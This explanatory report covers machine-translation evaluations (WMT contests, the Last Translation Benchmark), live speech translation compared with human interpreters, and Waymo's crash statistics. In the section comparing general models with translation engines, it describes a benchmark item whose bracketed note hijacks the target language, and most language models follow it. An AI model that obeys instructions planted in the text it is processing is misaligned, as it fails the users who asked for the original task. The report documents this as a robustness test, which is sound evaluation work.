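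Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators, who chose the better of a human and a machine translation. When the raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rest were ties. When they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%. On fluency, they preferred the human translations in both settings, more strongly for whole articles.

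Context affects ratings because many errors can't be detected from a single sentence. Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so an English translation may use "he" for a woman introduced two sentences earlier. A system that translates one sentence at a time may also spell the same person's name in two ways. A rater who sees only one sentence can't spot either mistake.

Antonio Toral and colleagues found a different flaw in the same test. About half of the Chinese source sentences were translations of English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, and it keeps traces of the language it came from, so these sentences were easier to translate into English than sentences first written in Chinese. On sentences first written in Chinese, the raters clearly preferred the human translations. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators saw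 a wider gap between human and machine translations than other raters did.

Both studies showed that the original test was too weak to detect the remaining difference between the Microsoft system and human translators, not that the system was poor. The 2020 contest had a similar problem. Its crowd raters had scored some machine translations as high as human ones or higher, but when Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark errors with the whole document in view, the human translations did clearly better.

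### The 2025 contest

WMT has run its contest every year since 2006. The organisers collect fresh texts, people and systems translate them, and raters score the results without being told which translations are human. By 2025 the organisers had met all the main objections raised in 2018: the source texts were originals rather than translations, and professional raters judged passages within whole documents.

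The 2025 organisers made the test harder by using a program that predicts how difficult a text is to translate and keeping the hardest news stories, social media threads and speech transcripts. For English news they took only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more literary style than plain reports. Research groups and companies submitted 36 of the 60 systems, and the organisers added 24 language models and commercial translation services. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and won in 14 language pairs. The human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that people rated.

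In nine language pairs, professional raters who saw whole documents scored at least one machine higher than the human translator, by more than chance would explain. Nobody had such a result in 2018. It still does not establish human parity, if parity means that raters cannot tell a system's work from a competent person's.

The comparison used one commissioned human translation of each text. The quality of such translations varies with the translator, the fee and the deadline, so a low score for one of them is weak evidence of what a good translator can do with enough time. In 2026 the organisers rewrote their instructions to translators, which suggests that they saw room for improvement.

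Average scores can also hide the mistakes that matter most to users, because a translation with one serious error that a professional would not make can still score better than one with more small slips. On special test sets within the 2025 contest, the best systems were still unreliable on non-standard spelling, complex grammar, specialist terms and grammatical gender. The organisers chose texts that a general reader can follow because the raters were language professionals without training in other subjects, so the results cover news and novels much better than contracts or drug leaflets.

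In the six pairs where the human translation was in the top group, the tie is also weak evidence, because a small test can easily produce ties. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) shows this with a subsample from the 2024 contest, on which error marking put seven of eight systems into one group. Using its own, more detailed rating method, the study found the machine translations more accurate than the human reference.

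### The 2026 contest

Raters in earlier contests saw one translation at a time and had to score consistently from one text to the next. In 2026 the organisers switched to contrastive rating, in which a rater sees several translations of the same text together, marks the errors in each and scores them against one another. They also had people rate nearly every entry, whereas in earlier years they had first dropped weak systems using automatic scores. To make this feasible, they used dynamic sampling, which decides during the campaign which translations to rate next. Each text came with an instruction, such as to use an informal tone or follow a glossary, and ignoring it counted as a translation error. WMT (2026) planned 23 translation directions, including English into Kazakh, Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian.

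For many directions the organisers commissioned no human translation, and for others they encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it. The contest has therefore largely stopped comparing machines with people working alone. The organisers presented their results as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in Budapest in October 2026, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

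General models stayed at the top of the ratings. Kanojia and colleagues entered their automatically chosen translations in the contest, where human raters scored them. Translations chosen from leading general models scored as well as the strongest entries, while those from smaller systems scored up to 17 points lower.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to score and rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations that a person had corrected came first, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle. This hints that people still add something when they correct machine output, perhaps because a second pass improves any text. But the language model may simply prefer translations that stay close to the wording of the source, as corrected machine output usually does. Human ratings of the same texts would be needed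 to separate the two explanations.

The remaining differences between translations can be subtle. One item in the 2026 test quoted an English speaker saying that a racehorse was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate's Czech version used a verb for going on a journey, while the human translator wrote that the horse galloped beautifully. A rater gave Google 70 points, the human translator 90 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100. Google's version ranked first on an automatic score.

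### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who reproduce the racehorse item, argue that ordinary test texts have become too easy to distinguish between strong systems. They therefore built the Last Translation Benchmark, a challenge set of 3,456 items in 109 languages that 260 contributors wrote or collected between May and September 2026. Most items are short texts of about 19 words, and a few are images, audio or video.

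To add an item, a contributor enters a text and a correct translation. The website then shows how about ten systems translate the text. The contributor looks for a serious mistake that the systems share and writes one or more checking rules that describe it. A language model applies the rules to every translation. The website accepts the item only if the human translation passes and no more than two of the ten systems do. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that an expert translator with the same information could get it right. On average, contributors tried about ten texts for every one they could submit.

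One item is to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The English word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, also means "sister" and refers to a woman. A translator has to infer from the men's record that both nurses are men, and so avoid *sestra*. Czech also uses different forms of "two" and "new" for men and women. The human translator wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, roughly "two new medical workers", in the masculine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote *sestry*. GPT-5.6 Sol translated "men's world record" correctly, so its Czech describes two women who hold a men's record.

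Other items involve idioms, slang, jokes or local customs. One is the Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" Most systems translate it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. In a Korean dialogue, a shopkeeper politely addresses an elderly customer with a word that literally means "grandmother", and most systems translate it as if the customer were a relative.

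Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text items for comparing systems, favouring the hardest and balancing the languages. They had six language models apply the rules, so the table gives a range of pass rates. They also had 22 people who knew the languages rate a sample of 317 items from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

| Translator | Items passed | Human rating, rules hidden | Human rating, rules shown |
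|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 90–100% | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 61 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 | 7–12% | 58 | 45 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39 | 28 |

The human pass rate is high by design, because an item was included only if it had a passing human translation. The ratings are more informative. The human translations scored only four points higher than Gemini's when the raters did not know the rules, but 23 points higher when they did. Some of the mistakes are evidently easy to overlook, and the raters may also have considered some of them less serious than the contributor did. Six language models that scored the same translations without the rules were much worse than people at spotting the problems, and all six rated Gemini's translations above the human ones.

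Zouhar and colleagues then put the checking rules into the translating models' prompts, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. This is partly because many rules contain the answer. If a rule specifies that *babka* means a pastry here, the model no longer has to work that out. But the jump also shows that the models usually had the vocabulary and grammar they needed, and had failed to detect the problem in the sentence. When the models wrote their own rules before translating, they reached only 12.9%, because writing a useful rule requires identifying the difficulty first. The organisers of the 2026 contest's separate task on specialist terms came to a similar conclusion, and subtitled their report "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

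Google Translate's pass rate of 2% is for sentences selected because most systems failed on them, so it doesn't show how often Google Translate gets ordinary sentences wrong. Imagine one system that mistranslates one ordinary sentence in 20 and another that mistranslates one in 1,000. If someone collects only sentences on which both fail, both score zero, and the fifty-fold difference between them disappears. The benchmark works the same way, except that up to two systems may pass an item. Its makers call it a stress test and warn against using it to estimate typical quality. Of the 29 models in the results, 19 were not on the website, so the contributors never saw them, but they failed most items too. Zouhar and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the best current score may well be higher than 40%.

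### Languages with little text

Most of the results so far concern languages with plenty of text to learn from. *Hy-MT3* compares systems' translations between Chinese and 32 widely used languages with their translations for 64 others that have less text. Two language models scored the translations from 0 to 100. Microsoft's translation service scored 86 on the widely used languages and 76 on the others, while the Chinese service Volcano scored 84 and 52. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94 on both groups.

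The gap may not have closed for the best models, because automatic judges are least reliable in these languages. The Kazakh documents that came out in Russian are one example. In another, from the same Tencent comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol translated between Mandarin and five other varieties, including Tibetan and Uyghur. One automatic method gave it 92 points and another gave it 72. Few people can check such translations, and few of them work for the companies that build the systems.

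The Last Translation Benchmark has an item in Sandawe, a language spoken in Tanzania, that means "What's your name?" When asked to translate it into Arabic, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined and suggested finding a linguist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a fluent Arabic sentence that means "Have you seen the rabbit?", which a reader who knows only Arabic would have no reason to doubt.

### General models against translation engines

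General models did better than dedicated engines in the 2025 contest, the Last Translation Benchmark and Tencent's comparison from November 2026. Averaged over Tencent's four general translation tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 92, against 71 for Microsoft's service, 73 for the Chinese company iFlytek's and 54 for Volcano. The exact figures may be biased, because one of the two judges was a faster mode of the DeepSeek model that got the top score, 94, and Zouhar and colleagues found that language models often prefer their own translations. But this bias can't easily explain why models from other companies led by about 20 points.

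Specialised systems still exist. Tencent's own translation model scored 88.5 in the same comparison while using only about three billion of its parameters for each word, so it costs far less to run than the leaders. But developers now build most such systems by training a general language model further on translations. Most entrants in the 2025 contest used language models, usually in this way.

Because general models can do more than translate, they also make new kinds of error. One item in the Last Translation Benchmark is to translate into French a text that begins with a bracketed note claiming that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate, which cannot follow instructions, translated the note into French along with the rest.

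General models have largely replaced narrow systems in translation, as the general-advance reading predicted. This makes translation better evidence for that reading than face matching, where purpose-built software still gets the best measured results. But translation is close to what language models learn anyway. They train on text in many languages, and developers who want to sell a model abroad have good reason to include translations in its training. Success at translation is therefore weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks than its difficulty for people might suggest. It counts for even less under Chollet's definition, because a human translator becomes competent after reading a tiny fraction of the text that these models needed.

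## Live speech translation: delay, accuracy and comparison with interpreters

A text translation system has the whole sentence before it starts, but a live system has to work from speech as it is spoken. It must recognise the words through noise and accents, and start translating before the speaker has finished, or the listener falls behind. When conference interpreters translate while someone is still talking, they call it simultaneous interpreting.

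Names are especially hard. For the World Health Organization's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), staff interpreters tested a commercial product on recorded speeches. "Brunei Dar Essalam", in a speech given in Chinese, came out in Arabic as "the brunette Russel". An interpreter who misses a president's name can say "the president" and carry on, whereas the product translated the wrong words.

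### What a system can say before the verb

German often puts the main verb at the end of a sentence. "Der Ausschuss hat den Vorschlag der neuen Ministerin abgelehnt" means "The committee rejected the new minister's proposal", and the word for "rejected" comes last.

| Newly heard words | Literal meaning | What a cautious system can add in English |
|---|---|---|
| Der Ausschuss | the committee | "The committee" |
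| hat | has | nothing, because *hat* may only mark the past tense |
| den Vorschlag | the proposal | nothing, because English needs the verb first |
| der neuen Ministerin | of the new minister | nothing |
| abgelehnt | rejected | "rejected the new minister's proposal" |

A system that waits for the verb leaves its listener in silence for most of the sentence. A system that guesses the verb can keep talking, and it will often guess right, because a committee is likely to do only a few things with a proposal. But if it says "accepted" and the verb turns out to be "rejected", the listener has heard the opposite of what the speaker said. A program that displays text can overwrite the wrong word, but one that speaks has to correct itself aloud while the speaker is already in the next sentence.

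Interpreters can also open with a neutral statement, such as "The committee has decided on the new minister's proposal", and add the outcome when they hear it. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) describes a language model that uses four similar tactics: cutting a sentence in two, summarising part of it, dropping words, and replacing a noun with a pronoun.

### How researchers measure the delay

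Latency is the delay between a speaker's words and their translation. A common measure compares each translated word with an ideal translator who speaks evenly through the sentence with no delay at all. If the sentence starts at time *S* and lasts *D* seconds, and the translation has *n* words, then

ideal time of word *i* = *S* + (*i* − 1) × *D* / *n*

latency = average of (time when word *i* ends − ideal time of word *i*)

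Suppose the German sentence lasts 3.5 seconds and each of the seven English words takes half a second to say. The ideal times run from 0 to 3 seconds. A system that waits for the end of the sentence before speaking finishes its words at 4, 4.5 and so on up to 7 seconds, a latency of 4 seconds. If it says "The committee" early, finishing those words at 1 and 1.5 seconds, and then waits for the verb, the latency is (2 × 1 + 5 × 3) / 7, or about 2.4 seconds. A system that guesses the verb can get down to 1 second, but its latency is the same whether it says "rejected" or "accepted", so a latency figure means little without a quality score.

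Average delay can also mislead. In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) found that a faulty system that stops translating partway through a talk can have a shorter average delay than a working one. They therefore also report the delay that 99% of words stay under. For one of their English-to-German systems, this was 6.3 seconds, against an average of 3.0. Other researchers also report the end offset, which is how long the translation continues after the speaker has stopped.

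Measured delay also doesn't fully capture what listeners notice. In *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (2026), two senior interpreters rated how well seven human interpreters kept pace in 622 passages between Chinese and English. The ratings depended on more than how soon each translation began.

### Chains and single models

Most commercial products have run separate programs in sequence. One program turns speech into text, a second translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. Engineers can replace any program with a better one, but an error in one passes to the next. If the first program writes "rule computing power" for "raw computing power", the second never receives the word "raw".

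A single model that translates speech directly into speech can preserve the speaker's tone of voice and does not depend on a transcript that may be wrong. But it has less data to train on, because recordings of the same speech in two languages are much scarcer than translated text.

The simplest rule for when to speak is to stay a fixed number of words behind the speaker. Many chains use a more flexible rule based on agreement. In the system of Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues, the speech recogniser re-transcribes the most recent audio about once a second, and the chain accepts only the words that match in successive attempts, apart from small differences in spelling. The translator follows a similar rule. With the German sentence, one translation attempt might produce "The committee accepted the proposal" and the next "The committee rejected the new minister's proposal". Only "The committee"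 matches, so the listener gets only those words.

Single models handle timing inside the network. Meta's Seamless models compute whether they have received enough speech to continue, and the operator can set the threshold, according to *DIAL-S2ST* (2026). Hibiki, a 2025 model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, learned its timing from training examples. According to *NaturalFlow* (2026), Hibiki's makers produced these examples by giving a translation model more and more of the source sentence and tracking the probability of the next correct word. A sudden jump showed that the model had enough of the sentence to produce that word. In the example, the probability of "rejected" would jump at *abgelehnt*. Hibiki speaks in bursts, and the pauses make it tiring to follow. Its successor, Hibiki-Zero, used reinforcement learning to shorten the delay while keeping the quality.

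### What the research systems achieve

Meta described SeamlessM4T in *Nature* in January 2025. The model accepts speech in 101 languages and can translate it into speech in 36. In Meta's own tests, its BLEU scores for speech-to-speech translation were up to 23% higher than those of the best chains. It was also about 50% more resistant to noise and changes of speaker when translating speech into text. SeamlessM4T translates only after an utterance has ended, but a related model, SeamlessStreaming, translates live.

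In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) compared that model with Hibiki-Zero and ByteDance's LiveInterpret 2.0. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and built none of the systems. For German to English, they used recordings of about 45 seconds made with computer-generated voices, and a neural network scored the translations from 0 to 100.

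| System | Average delay | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Hibiki-Zero | 3.3 seconds | 79.5 |
| SeamlessStreaming | 3.8 seconds | 79.0 |
| LiveInterpret 2.0 | 5.9 seconds | 88.6 |

The most accurate system was also the slowest, by more than two seconds. Clean synthetic voices are easier to translate than speech at a real conference.

On real ten-minute talks, the delay grew as the talk went on, and in translations from English to Japanese it passed 200 seconds near the end. Xue and colleagues trace this to the length of the translations, since a sentence usually takes longer to say in Japanese than in English, by up to about three seconds. If the average difference were 1.5 seconds, a system that translated everything at a normal speed would be 150 seconds behind after 100 sentences. Chinese translations are usually shorter than the English original, and LiveInterpret 2.0 kept up well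 when translating into Chinese. Its average delay into Japanese was only 9.4 seconds, partly because the measure excludes everything the system says after the speaker has finished.

Developers' own comparisons can show better results than this. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) presents a new system whose translations listeners rated as more complete and correct than LiveInterpret 2.0's at a similar delay. The listeners were not interpreters and heard 15 samples in each direction, so the result still needs to be confirmed in a larger test.

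### The IWSLT contests

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly contest similar to the one for text. In 2025, 32 teams took part across all its tasks (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*, 2025). The live task ranks systems by translation quality within a limit on delay. It had a fast class of about two seconds and a slow class of four to five, according to *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission* (2025), which describes an entry from Charles University in Prague. The entries produced text, so the results do not cover synthetic voices.

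Chained systems did best in the 2025 contest, according to Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues of the Polytechnic University of Valencia. Their entry that year was much faster than the winner but translated less well, and human raters clearly preferred the slower system. For 2026 they entered a fast and a slow version. By their own measurements on the contest's test set, the fast version translated English into German with an average delay of 1.9 seconds and scored 90.3, while the slow one took 3.4 seconds and scored 92.7. From Czech, which has freer word order, into English, an extra 1.2 seconds of delay raised the score from 77.6 to 82.8. The fast version also sometimes rewrites words it has already displayed, which a system that speaks aloud could not do.

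### Machines against professional interpreters

Controlled comparisons between machines and interpreters are still rare. Several studies gave the machine a finished transcript, so it did not have to recognise speech or translate under time pressure. ByteDance researchers reported human parity for an English–Chinese system in 2024, but they took their human benchmark from earlier literature instead of testing interpreters on the same speeches.

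*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more realistic comparisons, a live event at the University of Warsaw in June 2025 with a lecture in English and an introduction and audience questions in Polish. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial systems interpreted it at the same time. Two evaluators counted errors in three samples with about 2,070 source words in total. The accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27, and the two systems 53 and 51. These counts weight small and serious errors equally, but a higher proportion of the machines' errors were serious. One synthetic voice read a punctuation mark aloud as "dot".

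*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run in February 2026, of five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. Each person and system interpreted two recordings, each in two parts. The first was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and the second was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two experienced interpreters scored the transcripts, with the machine and human ones mixed together. They counted each serious error as one point and each minor error as a fifth of a point.

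The best system scored 7.0 on both parts of the speech, beating 22 of the 26 people on the first part and 21 on the second. On the interview, the best system score was 14.4 for each part, which beat 3 people on the first and 10 on the second, while the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1. Two of the five systems did worse than every human on every text, so the choice of product mattered as much as whether the text was a speech or an interview.

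People and machines also made different errors. In the second part of the speech, the best system left out almost nothing, while the eight best interpreters each dropped about six small details, plus several items from lists. But the system seriously distorted the meaning four times, compared with an average of 1.2 times for those interpreters. Listeners may believe a fluent but false sentence, whereas a missing detail only leaves them knowing less.

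In the interview, the systems made mistakes that no interpreter made. Amodei said of AI's progress that "that march has just been constant", and four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. When he said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", one system merged the two into thanks for not having to attend in person.

Ding's results come from one recording of each kind, so the gap between them may partly reflect the speakers, the interview's faster pace or its two voices. The test also favoured the machines in some ways, because Ding scored the final text on the screen, after any rewriting, and did not measure delay or voice quality. The interpreters also learned the topic only on arrival, whereas professionals normally prepare. Half of the human performances had the help of a live transcript, but the main pattern held with and without it.

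Interpreters also convey intent, such as doubt or politeness. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested how well translation systems do this on utterances from English and Spanish conversations. The best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale.

### Products in conferences, courts and conversations

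The WHO interpreters tested Wordly, a live translation product for conferences, on speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly in the organisation's six official languages. They graded the content of the 90 interpretations it produced, with 75% as the pass mark. Only one passed, and the average score was 46%. Wordly was sometimes more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, so it missed the last sentences of some speeches. Human interpreters usually stay within 5 seconds. In one speech, a fall in maternal deaths "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian.

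The interpreters chose speeches with strong accents, high speed and many names, so the average is a poor guide to performance on an easy talk. They did not grade human interpretations of the same speeches. The graders were also mostly language staff whose work was at stake. The examples of wrong names and numbers are better evidence than the percentages. Wordly may well have improved since.

Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, describe a mock trial in English and Romanian at the University of Surrey that used a speech translation system. They deducted points for each error according to its severity. The system was 93.6% accurate when it translated English into Romanian while the speaker was talking. When it waited for each speaker to finish, it was 91.1% accurate into Romanian and 87.6% into English. Professional conference interpreters had scored about 98%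 in a separate study, but with other speeches, so the comparison is only rough.

The lower scores for taking turns suggest that time pressure is not the only problem. Much of a trial consists of short questions and answers, and the system sometimes gave no translation, as with "Where had you been earlier that day?" It also turned "You may read it" into "Maybe you read it", a translation that received 92 out of 100 on one automatic measure.

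Mistakes matter less in ordinary conversation. The British consumer group Which? tried Apple's earbuds with four bilingual speakers, one each for Italian, Spanish, German and French (*We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*). The translations were generally accurate, though "British Airways" became "Briti shareway". The delay made natural conversation difficult, and testers found it distracting to hear the speaker and the translation at once. In noise, the Spanish translation lagged noticeably, but the German one did not. With so few speakers and no scores, these findings are users' impressions rather than measurements.

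The German speaker said her sister "has to work" this time, which the earbuds translated as "This time I have to work her". The original was probably *diesmal muss sie arbeiten*, in which *sie* can mean "she" or "her" and the main verb again comes last.

### Better listening, better translation or more speed

The Valencia team's records allow a rough breakdown of one year's progress. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues first paired a new translation model with their 2025 speech recogniser, then replaced the recogniser and adjusted the settings. All scores are for English talks translated into German.

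| System | Translation score | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 entry | 86.9 | about 3.4 seconds |
| 2025 recogniser with new translator | 91.1 | about 3.5 seconds |
| 2026 entry | 92.7 | about 3.4 seconds |
| 2026 entry with the speaker's research paper as background | 93.7 | about 3.4 seconds |

The new translation model accounted for roughly three quarters of the 5.8-point gain between the two entries. Better speech recognition and other changes accounted for the rest, and the delay hardly changed. These results come from one team, one language pair and an automatic score, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere. For example, SeamlessM4T's resistance to noise is mainly an improvement in speech recognition.

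The causes of the remaining errors depend on the speech and the product. Ding's raters compared the serious errors with the systems' own English transcripts to see which came from mishearing. In the prepared speech, mishearing caused four of the best system's five serious errors, so a better recogniser would help most there. In the interview, it caused only two of that system's eleven serious errors, but more than 80% of those made by the two weakest systems.

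The new translator in the Valencia chain was a compressed public version of Qwen 3.5, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It replaced a model built for translation. A smaller version of Qwen scored the same as a model of equal size that Google had trained specifically for translation, and it handled changes to its instructions better. The same thing happened in written translation, which supports the general-advance reading for this part of the chain. The recogniser and the rules for when to wait are still purpose-built. So far the larger model has not given the systems the judgement of the best interpreters, who left out minor details in the interview to keep the speaker's main point.

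## Driverless cars: crash records, recalls and incidents

A driverless car's mistakes can kill people, so American regulators make companies report the crashes of their automated cars, and researchers can compare those reports with the record of human drivers. Waymo, which runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, does well in the comparison. But between December 2025 and November 2026 it also announced five recalls, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and had mishandled an intersection where an officer was directing traffic.

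### The driving task

An automated driving system senses, predicts, plans and acts many times a second. Cameras and radar record the surroundings, as do distance-measuring lasers on Waymo's cars, and neural networks label what is there, such as a van, a cyclist or a traffic cone. For each road user, the system usually predicts several possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each, and it plans its own path and speed around them. Some developers now build parts of general models into these steps.

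In ordinary traffic, much of a driverless car's advantage comes from constant attention and fast reactions. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second and needs about 13 metres to stop under hard braking. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 20 metres before it starts to brake and stops after 33 metres. If a computer reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before braking and stops after 17 metres. These reaction times are illustrative, but a tired or distracted person can easily take longer than 1.5 seconds.

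People use "self-driving" for two different products. With a Level 2 system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 car has nobody on board to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous, so attention drifts, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. The crash record of a Level 2 system therefore measures the driver and the computer together, and is poor evidence of how the computer would drive alone.

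Waymo's crash record measures its software, maps and remote helpers together. Before the company opens a service in an area, it maps the area in detail, including lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and the software compares what the sensors detect with the map. The map is less help where the road has since changed, for example where a crew has put out cones. A car can also contact a remote helper for more information about a difficult or unusual scene. Waymo cites an outside audit which concluded that its cars still count as autonomous by the industry's standards. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road, which Waymo attributed to an unusual surge in their requests for confirmation.

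### Why the comparison with people is hard

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact their automated cars made. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers in the US, by contrast, generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that the police never hear about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. Researchers can correct for the missing reports by assuming, for example, that 100 injury crashes took place for every 68 in police files. But the 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city.

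Raw counts can mislead too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road, while the number per million miles was falling. Rates can also mislead if their units don't match. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that runs one of the cars will record one crash in 100 miles, so researchers have to compare its rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile driven by people, not the number of crashes. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles, so using the second figure would make a driverless fleet look about 75% worse than it is.

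People crash more often in a dense city centre than in a suburb, and more often late at night than during the day. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to the districts where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for time of day because public records of how far people drive are yearly averages.

### Waymo's figures

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, at about 0.01 per million miles against 0.21. That last comparison is based on few crashes, as the company's percentages imply that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

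The gap is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. The table gives the number of injury crashes, regardless of fault, and the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
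| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car has much less control over being hit from behind than over running into others.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was again at intersections. Waymo designed the method and did the counting, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can repeat the work because the crash reports and Waymo's mileage are public.

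Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found that injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, and property damage claims 88% less frequent. Compared with people who drove recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 90% and 86%, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

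### The insurance institute's count

To deal with the reporting problem, the IIHS researchers removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding the crashes that people fail to report. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, which left 736.

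For each of these, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. These judgements are subjective, but they agree fairly well with what happened. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

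Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles:

64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same cities had about 900,500 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

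| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means almost nothing because it comes from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

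Adjusting for the mix of cities hardly changes the overall comparison. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the largest share of human driving may well have been in Los Angeles. At the usual human crash rate in each city, people driving the same miles as Waymo would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The institute's method and Waymo's disagree most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers and Waymo's give 90%. The institute used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the crowded districts where its taxis work. The institute's method therefore probably understates the human crash rate on Waymo's routes in the city. Across all cities, the two methods agree closely on the reduction. The institute found 0.28 injury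 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%, while Waymo found 82%. Waymo's rates for both its own cars and human drivers are more than twice the institute's, because the company counts every alleged injury and adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate. The close agreement between two different ways of making the data comparable is good evidence that the gap is real.

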